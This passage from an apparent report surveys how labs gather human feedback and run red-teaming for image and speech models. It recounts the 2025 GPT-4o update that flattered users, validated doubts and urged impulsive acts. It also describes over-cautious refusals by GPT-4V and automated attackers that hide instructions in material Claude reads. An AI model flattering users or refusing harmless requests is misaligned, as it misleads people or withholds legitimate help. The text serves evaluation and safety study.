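Users would recognize their usual model's voice, so the platform gave that model a different voice for the comparison. It paired only voices of the same apparent gender. It also held back both answers until both models had started responding, which kept slow loading from influencing votes. But this removed response speed from the comparison, and speed matters a great deal in conversation.

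The full study covered 11 models and more than 60 languages, and English accounted for 65% of comparisons. Six of the models gave spoken answers. The table shows their Elo scores in March 2026, before and after adjusting for the answers' length and formatting.

| Model | Elo score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1060 | 1075 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1059 | 1102 |
| Grok Voice | 1024 | 1093 |
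| Qwen 3 Omni | 1000 | 1000 |
| GPT Realtime | 962 | 1015 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 920 | 973 |

ChatLab users preferred longer answers even when they could listen to them. ChatLab also displayed a transcript beside each spoken answer, and some users evidently read it, since formatting visible only on screen had a small effect on the votes. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with Broukhim and colleagues' finding that length influenced listeners less than readers. It is debatable whether to adjust for length, since some people may have wanted the extra detail.

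The reasons users gave are more useful than their votes for deciding what to fix. Mishearing accounted for 51% of GPT Realtime 1.5's failures. One user mentioned an interview with a company called Quest Management and got an answer about risk management. Another spoke a Nigerian language, and the model mistook it for incoherent speech and recommended mental health support. Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio lost mainly because of how it sounded. With only the votes, a lab might have collected more voice recordings for both models, although GPT Realtime 1.5 probably needed more varied input speech.

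The types of failure also changed over a conversation. Inadequate content accounted for 23% of failures on the first turn and 43% from the eleventh turn on. A lab that collects comparisons only on opening questions would therefore see too few of the failures that bother people later.

A single score per model also leaves out how particular pairs of models compare. On the usual Elo scale, the 42-point gap between the two GPT Realtime models means the older one should win about 56% of their direct comparisons. Gosai and colleagues report that it won roughly three out of four. They don't give the total number of votes, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

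### Comparing whole conversations

Two answers to the same recorded question are easy to compare. But when users can interrupt, each conversation develops differently, and Gosai and colleagues concede that side-by-side votes on single answers won't be enough for full-duplex models.

One way to compare speech models is to have people make a complete call to each. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes a test in which each participant gets a task, such as booking a dental appointment, and attempts it with two anonymous models. The participant then chooses the better model and answers further questions. The models can use software tools to carry out the task, so the test also measures whether they succeed.

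Preference scores and task completion rates can rank models differently. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live has the highest preference score, 1046, but completed only 74.6% of its tasks. OpenAI's GPT Realtime from August 2025 scores 944 and completed 89.4%. Each result comes from about 750 samples, and the margins of error for task success don't overlap. A lab that trained only on callers' preferences could end up with a model that callers like but that completes fewer of their tasks.

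OpenAI evaluated GPT-Live, which it released in July 2026, by having people compare it with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. They judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness, and said which they preferred overall. They preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time and its smaller version 69.2% of the time, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

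OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part. Even with only 50 independent comparisons, the margin of error on 75.7% would be about 12 points, so GPT-Live-1's lead is probably real. The difference between the two versions is less certain. Collecting 2,500 comparisons, the number Google used in each Imagen 3 study, would take 417 to 833 hours of conversation.

### Preferences as training data

Researchers outside the four labs have begun to train on preferences about speech. *SDiaReward* (2026) introduces a reward model for spoken dialogue, trained on 11,000 preference pairs containing 200 hours of audio. The model scores both the content of a conversation and whether the speech sounds spontaneous, which a reward model given only transcripts can't detect.

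AI feedback can replace human raters. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DPO on pairs ranked by automatic measures of meaning, audio quality, intelligibility and emotion. One model trained on a combination of the first three beat the model it started from on 52.6% of samples, which is a small gain unless many of the other samples were ties.

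OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it trains on people's choices between spoken answers. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) refers only generally to information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which could cover transcripts, acted answers, rankings or all of them. The card also says that OpenAI built some safety tests from recordings that users had agreed to share, but these tests measure the model rather than train it. OpenAI's announcements of GPT-Realtime-2 (*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026) and of GPT-Live-1 for developers (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026) give benchmark results but don't mention raters or preference data.

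Neither Meta's account of Llama 3's speech capabilities nor Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Omni Flash mentions preference training data. Anthropic may have had less use for such data because developers couldn't send audio directly to Claude, as Gosai and colleagues noted in March 2026.

Labs can also buy these judgments. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, a vendor's post about its own benchmark, advertises a service that produces human preference data for "frontier AI labs" but doesn't name any. The benchmark includes 785,000 ratings of text read aloud by software but only 48,000 ratings of models that answer speech with speech.

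## Testers who search for harmful behaviour

Most of the feedback described so far concerns ordinary requests, which seldom bring out a model's worst behaviour. Red-teamers look for it by making requests that few users would make. Each success gives the lab an example of something the model should stop doing.

### From a failure to training data

Suppose a tester uploads a photograph of a man in a suit outside a courthouse and asks what crime he committed. The model answers "fraud", although nothing in the picture supports this and the man could be a lawyer. The tester saves the prompt and the answer, and staff file the case under a policy against baseless judgments about people.

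The lab can keep the prompt as a test question and check whether later versions make the same mistake. An annotator can write a better answer for supervised fine-tuning, such as one saying that the photograph doesn't show why the man is there. Or a rater can choose between the bad answer and a better one, and the lab can use that choice to train the reward model.

Google followed a similar process for Gemini 1.0. It listed about 20 types of harm and collected requests for each. Policy experts and engineers wrote some of the requests after seeing the model fail, and others came from language models and automated red teaming. Google then collected safe, helpful answers from people and had a model revise other answers to fit the company's content policies. It also added comparisons about safety to the reward model's training data.

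A prompt used in training is a poor test question, because the model may have learned little beyond that one case. Google kept separate sets of harmful requests for development and for final checks. A group outside the development team usually ran the final checks and gave the people training the model only general findings.

Training on failures can also make a model too cautious. If every training example about a photo of a man outside a courthouse ends in a refusal, the model may refuse even to describe his suit. Labs also test harmless requests on sensitive subjects to catch this problem.

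### Expert testers for GPT-4V

OpenAI brought in outside experts to test how GPT-4V handled images, and thanked 25 testers by name. It lists six areas where their feedback was especially useful.

| Area | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| Science | The model merged two neighbouring labels in a diagram into one meaningless term |
| Medical advice | It gave both right and wrong answers to the same question |
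| Stereotypes and baseless judgments | When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, it focused on her weight |
| Disinformation | It recognized false claims in some images but not others |
| Hateful content | It explained the history of a symbol but missed its use by modern hate groups |
| Visual weaknesses | When a tester showed it state flags and asked where to move, it favoured the first flag |

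Some of these failures are hard to find by rating single answers. A recommendation to move to a particular state looks reasonable by itself, and the problem appears only when someone swaps the flags and asks again. Red-teamers can run small experiments like this, while a rater usually sees only the answers the lab has chosen.

OpenAI added reviewed red-team prompts to GPT-4V's training data, which taught the model to refuse questions that called for baseless judgments about people. One example pairs a photograph of a person with a question about their personality type, and the desired answer is a one-sentence refusal.

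To create requests for help with illegal acts, OpenAI took its text requests and replaced the two most harmful phrases in each, as identified by GPT-4, with pictures. Human review of these requests matters because a picture can suggest something other than the phrase it replaces. If the new request is harmless, training the model to refuse it teaches the model to refuse things it should help with.

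After this training, GPT-4V refused 100% of the requests for baseless judgments in OpenAI's internal tests and 97.2% of the requests for illegal advice. OpenAI also wanted refusals to be short, but the share of refusals in the right style reached only 50% for baseless judgments, up from 7.5%, and 72.2% for illegal advice, up from 44.4%.

GPT-4V may have become too cautious, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it refused harmless questions about people. OpenAI called its approach conservative and hoped later models could answer more questions in low-risk situations. GPT-4V also refused most questions about age and race, although blind users in a pilot had asked for descriptions of people's visible features.

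### Four phases of testing for GPT-4o

OpenAI used a larger group to test GPT-4o: more than 100 external red-teamers between March and June 2024. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and had backgrounds in fields including chemistry, law, child safety and linguistics. They tested the model in four phases, as OpenAI added safety measures and enabled more kinds of input and output.

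| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text |
| 2 | 30 | With early safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, text |
| 3 | 65 | With improved safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio |

The phases add up to 170 places, so some people probably took part in more than one. The first group could only make single requests, while the last group held live conversations in the iPhone app and then labelled them in an internal tool. Starting with a small group lets a lab fix obvious faults before it pays 65 people to test the model. But testers could not try video until the last phase, when OpenAI was already choosing between final candidates and presumably had less time to retrain the model.

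Some findings were specific to sound. OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence that the model's safety training held up less well when the audio was noisy, echoing or poor, or when someone interrupted the model. Testers also got the model to repeat false claims aloud, and worried that an emotional delivery could make such claims more persuasive than they would be as text.

OpenAI designed several of its numerical tests around the testers' data. It sometimes replayed their cases in different voices to see whether a safety measure still worked. At other times, it used their insights to generate synthetic data aimed at a particular weakness. One discovery could therefore lead to many examples that no tester wrote, though OpenAI doesn't say how many it generated or how it used them in training.

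### Do refusals carry over to images and speech?

Labs had large collections of text safety examples before they built multimodal models. It would save a lot of work if a model trained on these also refused harmful requests in other forms. Google and OpenAI reached different conclusions about whether it does.

Google found that text-only safety examples were ineffective against harmful requests that combined text and images. Certain pairings of picture and question could lead early Gemini models to produce captions that broke Google's policies. Google therefore built multimodal safety examples for fine-tuning. For its tests, it had experienced content moderators find images and write questions, since generated images might not have been as varied as users' own pictures, and people judged the models' answers. Google reports notable improvements in later models but gives no figures.

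OpenAI found that GPT-4o's refusals carried over well from text to speech. It had software read its existing text safety tests aloud to the model, then used an automatic text classifier to score transcripts of the spoken answers. OpenAI published two sets of results, one in the main text of its system card and one in an appendix.

| Measure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Answer not unsafe, main results | 0.95 | 0.93 |
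| Harmless request not refused, main results | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Answer not unsafe, appendix | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Harmless request not refused, appendix | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In the main results, the share of unsafe answers rose from about 5% to 7%. OpenAI doesn't say how many questions it used. With 1,000 independent questions in each form, this difference would be just within the margin of error, but with 10,000 it would be clearly outside it. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the results in the appendix are better for both text and speech.

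The conclusions most likely differ because the speech test kept all the words of the original request, so a model that understands speech can recognize the harmful request and refuse it. With images, the harm may exist only in the combination of image and text. For example, a photograph of a crying classmate and the request "Write something funny about this" are each harmless alone, but together they amount to a request for help with bullying. A model can't learn to connect the two from text-only safety examples.

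But OpenAI also had to take extra measures with GPT-4V when an image contained the whole request in writing. OpenAI turned known text attacks into screenshots and met its target of having the model refuse all of them only after adding safety training and a separate refusal system. It also ran software that reads the text in images and checks it for harmful content. OpenAI may have needed these measures because a spoken sentence is usually addressed to the model, whereas writing in a picture may be a street sign or a newspaper headline, which the model has to distinguish from a request.

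Speech can also require new safety examples. For instance, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify people by their voices. The words of such a request may be harmless, because the harm depends on whose voice is in the recording. Refusals learned from text may therefore carry over when the words alone reveal the harm, but not when the model also has to interpret a sound or a picture.

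The two labs' methods could also explain part of the difference. Google's moderators designed their questions to make the model fail, while OpenAI reused text questions that were not written for speech. OpenAI's synthetic voices didn't reproduce the noise and interruptions that had caused problems in red teaming. Because OpenAI scored transcripts, an answer with polite words but a cruel tone would have passed.

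Neither lab published an experiment that would show how much safety training on text carries over to other kinds of input. Such an experiment would give a model with only text safety training the same harmful requests as text, speech, writing in an image, and a combination of words and pictures. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o to refuse certain spoken requests, such as those for copyrighted audio, and this training may have helped it refuse others. Some of what OpenAI calls carry-over from text could therefore come from training on speech.

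### Anthropic's tests with images

Anthropic published its first detailed results for images with Claude 3. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) describes how the company's Trust and Safety team held conversations with the models about images related to subjects such as fraud, weapons, hate speech and child safety. Anthropic also used external red-teamers, according to AIwire (2024). The tests helped Anthropic check the whole system, including the model and the classifiers that look for harmful content.

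The team judged each conversation pass or fail on whether the model had responded harmlessly, and separately on whether it had described the image accurately and given a thorough, informative answer. Claude 3 Opus responded harmlessly to 370 of 378 prompts and Claude 3 Sonnet to 375. The difference between eight failures and three could easily be due to chance.

The second judgment revealed problems that the first would not have. Models sometimes misidentified what was in an image or didn't acknowledge that it was harmful, especially when the text beside it seemed innocent. If a model mistakes a weapon for a kitchen tool and gives cleaning advice, its answer may be harmless only by luck. Anthropic used such harmless but unsatisfactory answers to improve its models, but it doesn't say whether they became example answers, preference comparisons or something else.

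Paid workers also red-teamed Claude through data work platforms. Anthropic used their work mainly for safety research, but also used some of it for training. The company did not say how much of the work involved images.

By 2026, image tests were less prominent in Anthropic's safety results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has no section on red teaming with images, though images still come up in tests on particular subjects. Policy experts who reviewed conversations about disordered eating found that the model had become slightly more willing to comment on users' health from pictures of their bodies. Anthropic reduced this on its own website through the standing instructions it gives the model. A single score for image safety would probably have hidden such a specific problem, but without one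 it is hard to tell whether Claude has become safer with images overall since 2024.

### What people still do in 2026

Much of the conversation in Anthropic's safety tests is now between two models. For tests with several turns, policy experts describe an imaginary user, including the user's goals and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. In its tests on influence operations, Anthropic used 16 scenarios to generate 160 conversations. In 2024, Anthropic's staff themselves held the conversations about images.

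People still decide what to test and interpret many of the results. After the automated scoring, Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts and noticed that the model sometimes helped before it was clear what the user wanted, or complied with requests it had already refused. A pass rate wouldn't have revealed either pattern. But a simulated user can try only the kinds of tactics that the experts describe, so this method is better at measuring known weaknesses than at finding new ones.

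In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic uses a model that imitates a human red-teamer and can contact the target model up to 400 times per session. When the target refuses, the attacking model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Software then checks whether the attacking model reached its goal. Automatic checking works for computer tasks with a clear outcome, but would be harder for judging whether a description of a photograph is demeaning.

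Anthropic also hired outside companies to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of testing, an average of one every 41 seconds, so software presumably sent many of them. It reported 11 possible breaches, but a review of the transcripts found that none had produced a working attack with Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs used more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say how many were manual. The security company Gray Swan used a fully automated attacker.

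Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people, but the results depend heavily on which attacker is used. Anthropic (2026) describes two tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, in which attackers hid instructions in material the model would come across while working. One test used an attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. It made 10,800 attempts, 200 in each of 54 scenarios, and succeeded less than once in 1,000 attempts on both coding and computer-use tasks.

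In the other test, a public benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 24.4% of the time when Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen, and 0.2% of the time when it was coding. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 per attempt would give only about 1.5% within 15 attempts. The two tests also used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an attacker that learned the weaknesses of older models may not show how safe a new model is.

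Anthropic decides where to use people partly by how capable a model is. It used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, because the model was less capable than Anthropic's best models. For more advanced models, it also runs tests with human experts and participants. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic also consults outside specialists in fields such as terrorism, child safety and mental health, then uses difficult prompts to test the concerns they identify.

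Anthropic doesn't report what share of its testing hours, prompts or discoveries comes from people. Its 2026 documents show that models write many of the test messages and grade some of the answers, while people choose the subjects, design scenarios, attack the safeguards and review transcripts. The documents don't cover how OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta divide this work.

People outside these planned tests find failures too. Anthropic runs private bug bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to look for weaknesses in its models, and users can report safety problems to the company by email.

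## Feedback from users

Users can easily press a button beneath a bad answer, while few will email the lab about one. They also submit their own photographs, recordings and questions, so the lab sees situations that its staff and vendors didn't think to test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4V widely, it tested the model with two smaller groups of users.

### The first users of GPT-4V

In March 2023, OpenAI and Be My Eyes, an organization that builds tools for blind and low-vision people, began developing Be My AI, which uses GPT-4V to describe photos that users take with their phones. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool until early August. By September, the group had grown to 16,000 and requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

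Testers reported hallucinations, basic errors, and limits imposed by the product's design and by policy. According to OpenAI, the hallucinations and errors became rarer and less severe during the trial, and testers noticed that the model read text better and gave fuller descriptions. OpenAI doesn't publish error rates or say how much of the improvement came from training on the testers' reports.

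These testers knew what they needed from a description, but many couldn't check it against the photo. If the model invents a dish while reading a menu, a blind user will find out when they try to order it, but they may never learn that the model got the colour of a jacket wrong. The testers' reports probably missed many errors that users had no easy way to notice. Be My Eyes let users switch to a human volunteer, who could check the description. It also warned them not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street.

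Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of people they met or saw on social media. OpenAI withheld this feature because of privacy, the law and possible bias. It said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My AI describe people's features without naming them, and hoped to someday find a way for blind users to identify people. User feedback alone can't settle this question, because it leaves out the people in the photographs.

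The second group was more than a thousand developers, who tested GPT-4V for three months. OpenAI also analysed a sample of their requests from July and August 2023 to learn how often people used the model to identify someone, get medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A fifth of the sampled prompts were requests for a general explanation or description of an image. On closer analysis, OpenAI also found requests for diagnoses, treatment recommendations and advice on taking medication.

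OpenAI used the findings to refine its tests, models and safeguards. A sample of requests includes some from people who would never file a report, but it doesn't show whether the answers helped them. Developers with early access are also likely to try things that ordinary users wouldn't.

### What a click can mean

Once a model is in a product, the lab can collect reactions from everyone who uses it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI looks at all three in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new model before the rest. Arena is a public site where people vote on models. To rank models that carry out longer tasks, it also measures file downloads, retries and signs of disapproval, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

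Each of these reactions has an innocent explanation that a lab could mistake for a judgment of quality.

| Reaction | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The output pleased or annoyed the user | Only some users bother, and they may reward agreement |
| Choice between two outputs | One was better for this prompt | Both may be wrong, and position on the screen can matter |
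| Regeneration | The user wanted something else | Some people just want more pictures to choose from |
| Edit | Part of the output needed changing | People often edit the picture they like best |
| Download | The output was good enough to keep | It may be the least bad of several, or a funny mistake |

Suppose a user generates a poster for a school play four times, asks for a larger title on the third version and downloads the result. If the lab counts regenerations and edits as complaints, it records two against the third poster, although that was the user's favourite. The whole sequence is much more informative than any one click, but the lab still has to guess why the user rejected the other three.

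Until September 2026, Arena's steerability score recorded only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score well, while getting things right the first time earned no credit. Arena now evaluates every turn that it can judge. A lab that rewarded an image generator for successful repairs would have to avoid the same problem.

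The labs say little about which user reactions they use for training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses thumbs ratings in training, and Anthropic says it may train on thumbs ratings too. OpenAI describes users' choices between two answers and their usage patterns as measurements in A/B tests, not as training data. Neither company names regenerations, edits or downloads as training data in these accounts. Google's summary of its training data doesn't separate users' preferences from those of paid raters, and the comparisons Meta describes for Llama 3 came from annotators.

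### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's system prompt. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

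The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several weighted reward signals. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

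A hypothetical example shows how weights can have this effect. A user shares a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering one.

| | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Predicted user rating | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Combined, with 20% weight on ratings | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Combined, with 50% weight on ratings | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The answers and the users' opinions are the same in the last two rows, but the change in weight makes training favour flattery in the final row. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

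OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Results from its standard tests looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. Users who tried the model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just added to training. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that uses their ratings.

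Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive numbers instead of these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The two can differ, since a user may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant but feel differently a year later.

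OpenAI doesn't mention images or speech in either account, so the episode isn't evidence that the update made GPT-4o worse at reading pictures or changed how its voice sounded. But the mechanism doesn't depend on text. Users might also reward a model for praising their paintings, accepting their mistaken reading of a chart, or sounding warm while it gives bad advice. How often they would is unknown. They may be harsher about visual errors, such as calling a dog a cat, because they can check the photo themselves.

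User ratings are more suitable as a reward for generated pictures, because pleasing the user is much of the point. They are riskiest when the picture also has to be accurate. For example, someone who wants to brighten a photo of a flat for a rental listing may give a thumbs up to a version that makes the rooms look bigger than they are.

### Voting on public sites

Users also rate models on public sites that compare models from many companies. The largest is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A user enters a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. For image understanding, the user uploads a picture in the first turn and the site picks two models at random. *VisionArena* (2025) describes this process and introduces a dataset of 230,000 such conversations. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes a similar site, run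 by Artificial Analysis, for generated pictures. Unlike paid raters in side-by-side evaluations, voters choose their own prompts and don't answer detailed questions about quality.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which labs also use to train reward models. Arena fits all the scores at once, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models can be ranked against each other even if no user has compared them directly. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their direct comparisons.

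Voters have habits that can distort the scores. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons midway. It found that these voters favoured the model on the left, and that models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the formula. For position alone, a simplified version is

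$$P(\text{left wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{left}} - s_{\text{right}} + b)}}$$

where $s$ is a model's score and $b$ is the advantage of being on the left. If two equally good models meet many times and the left one wins 52% of the votes, $b$ is 0.08, and the extra wins no longer raise anyone's score.

Arena also limits who can vote and which votes count. Until March 2026, members of its Discord community could vote on videos that other people had requested. Since then, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote, and that person knows what the prompt meant. Other voters may just pick the prettier clip. Arena also removes votes that follow statistically unusual patterns. In 2025, it had to filter its image-understanding votes because some people were requesting images from models that could only output text.

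Arena has collected far more votes on image generators than on models that interpret images. On 13 March 2026, it had 694,202 votes on 102 models that interpret images. On 3 June, it had 5,367,560 votes on 66 image generators. By 29 November, its art category alone had 953,510 votes on 88 generators. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports more than 82 million votes across all kinds of models by mid-2026.

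Even these totals leave some rankings uncertain. In March, the top-ranked image-understanding model scored 1288, give or take 8 points, and the third scored 1278, give or take 13, so their order could easily have been different. The winner was much clearer in the June ranking of image generators, where the first model, from OpenAI, was 104 points ahead of the second.

Companies care about these positions. When Microsoft AI released an image generator in August 2026, it put the model's second place on Arena in the headline. The votes can also help companies improve their models. Under LMArena's May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), a company testing an unreleased model received its score and up to 20% of the votes. The site also offered data to companies for improving their models. According to The Next Web (2026), Arena now sells detailed analyses of its users' feedback to AI labs and other businesses,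 so it earns money from companies it ranks.

### The dispute over private tests

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) accused the site of favouring large companies. The researchers had found 27 unreleased Meta models in the voting for the main leaderboard in the month before Meta released Llama 4, and another 16 in the voting for the image leaderboard. Companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which develops competing models.

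Their statistical argument is that a score from a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so whoever picks the highest of several scores tends to pick a lucky one. In March 2026, image-understanding models with about 3,000 votes had margins of error of around 12 or 13 points. If a company tested 16 equally good versions with that margin, the highest score would be about 11 points too high on average. On that month's leaderboard, 11 extra points would have moved the 11th-place model up to 7th.

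In a test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model for images and text. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena's operators replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. The operators' stronger argument was that votes keep arriving after a model's release, so luck in the earlier votes matters less and less. They estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as more votes came in.

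The researchers' simulation had suggested much larger gains, but they describe it inconsistently. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. The operators objected that these figures depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would differ. This is a fair objection to the figures, but the scores of the two Aya-Vision-32B versions suggest that real versions do differ.

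If a company tests 16 versions and releases the one that voters like best, that version will keep winning as new votes come in, provided its advantage comes from real differences between the versions. The operators consider this a benefit because the site helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will learn to please the site's voters instead of making better models.

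Llama 4 gave some reason to worry about leaderboard scores. Meta had entered what the leaderboard's operators called "a customized model to optimize for human preference", so people who looked up Llama 4's score saw the result of a different model from the one they could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made the customization clearer and promised to add the downloadable version.

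The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and suspected that only some companies knew they could run several tests. The operators answered that their rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. They said they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

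Access matters partly because companies can train on what they collect. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of the site's data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site's operators replied that this benchmark has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. The experiment used text, so the gain could be quite different for a model that interprets images.

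Since September 2025, the operators have marked the score of any model that was tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. This deals with lucky scores, but their May 2025 policy still allowed companies to test several versions and keep the losing scores private. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be public and for a strict limit on the number of versions tested, such as three at a time.

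### What happens to an uploaded photo

A vote or rating about a picture is of little use for training without the picture, which may show someone's home, child or medical records. Whether a lab may keep the picture depends on its terms and the type of account.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* let users of its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users who hadn't chosen by 8 October had to do so before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if users agree and 30 days if they refuse. The change covers new and resumed chats, but Anthropic won't use deleted conversations for future training.

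Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the data includes the entire conversation "along with any content". Anthropic doesn't list images or recordings separately, but this wording presumably covers an uploaded photo. Files in a connected service such as Google Drive are exempt unless the user copies their contents into the chat. Incognito chats are exempt too, even if the user has agreed to training.

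When a user rates one of Claude's answers with the thumbs buttons, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists such feedback separately from the general permission to train. For example, a user who has refused that permission might upload a photo of a prescription and press thumbs down when Claude misreads the dose. Anthropic may then train on the conversation despite the refusal. Such an example could improve the model, but the user may have meant only to complain about the misread dose.

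Business customers have more protection by default, since Anthropic doesn't train on material from its commercial products unless they allow it. But a thumbs rating can also count as permission, according to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic's page for commercial customers. An employee who rates an answer about a confidential diagram could therefore share more than the employer intended.

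Anthropic unlinks chats and feedback from a user's identity, such as an email address, before using them for training. It also uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. A photo showing a face or a street sign can still reveal who or where someone is after the email address is removed, and Anthropic doesn't explain how its filters handle images.

Anthropic may also analyse conversations it flags for safety review and use them to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has opted out of general training. Users can't tell from these help pages when a person, rather than software, looks at a flagged or rated conversation, or whether anyone will see a picture they upload.

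Users can withdraw permission to train on their data at any time, but this affects only future training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the data stays in models Anthropic has already trained and in training that has already started.

OpenAI, Google and Meta each set their own terms, so users cannot learn from any of these rules what happens to a photo they upload to ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI.

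## The workers, the vendors and the pay

The people who review pictures and recordings for AI labs usually work for other companies. Labs buy much of their human feedback from data vendors, which hire employees, contract with freelancers or use subcontractors.

### From the lab to the worker

Workers may not know which model a project is for or what the lab hopes to improve. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an English-language feature, Katya (a pseudonym) describes working for the data vendor Mercor. She and several hundred others wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them. Her managers called the lab "the client" and never told her whose model it was. The project stopped two days after she started. In her next job for Mercor, she rated a chatbot's conversations with real users. Many of the conversations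 were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English.

Some Kenyan annotators on Remotasks didn't know the platform belonged to Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, according to an investigation cited in Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*.

The outsourcing firm Sama supplied workers in Nairobi for Meta's AI systems, including those in its Ray-Ban glasses, and the workers knew whose models they were training. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed one of them under the name Grace. She said that they did their tasks in Meta's software and that Meta's tracking system recorded everything from bathroom breaks to productivity. Meta nevertheless maintained that Sama was her employer.

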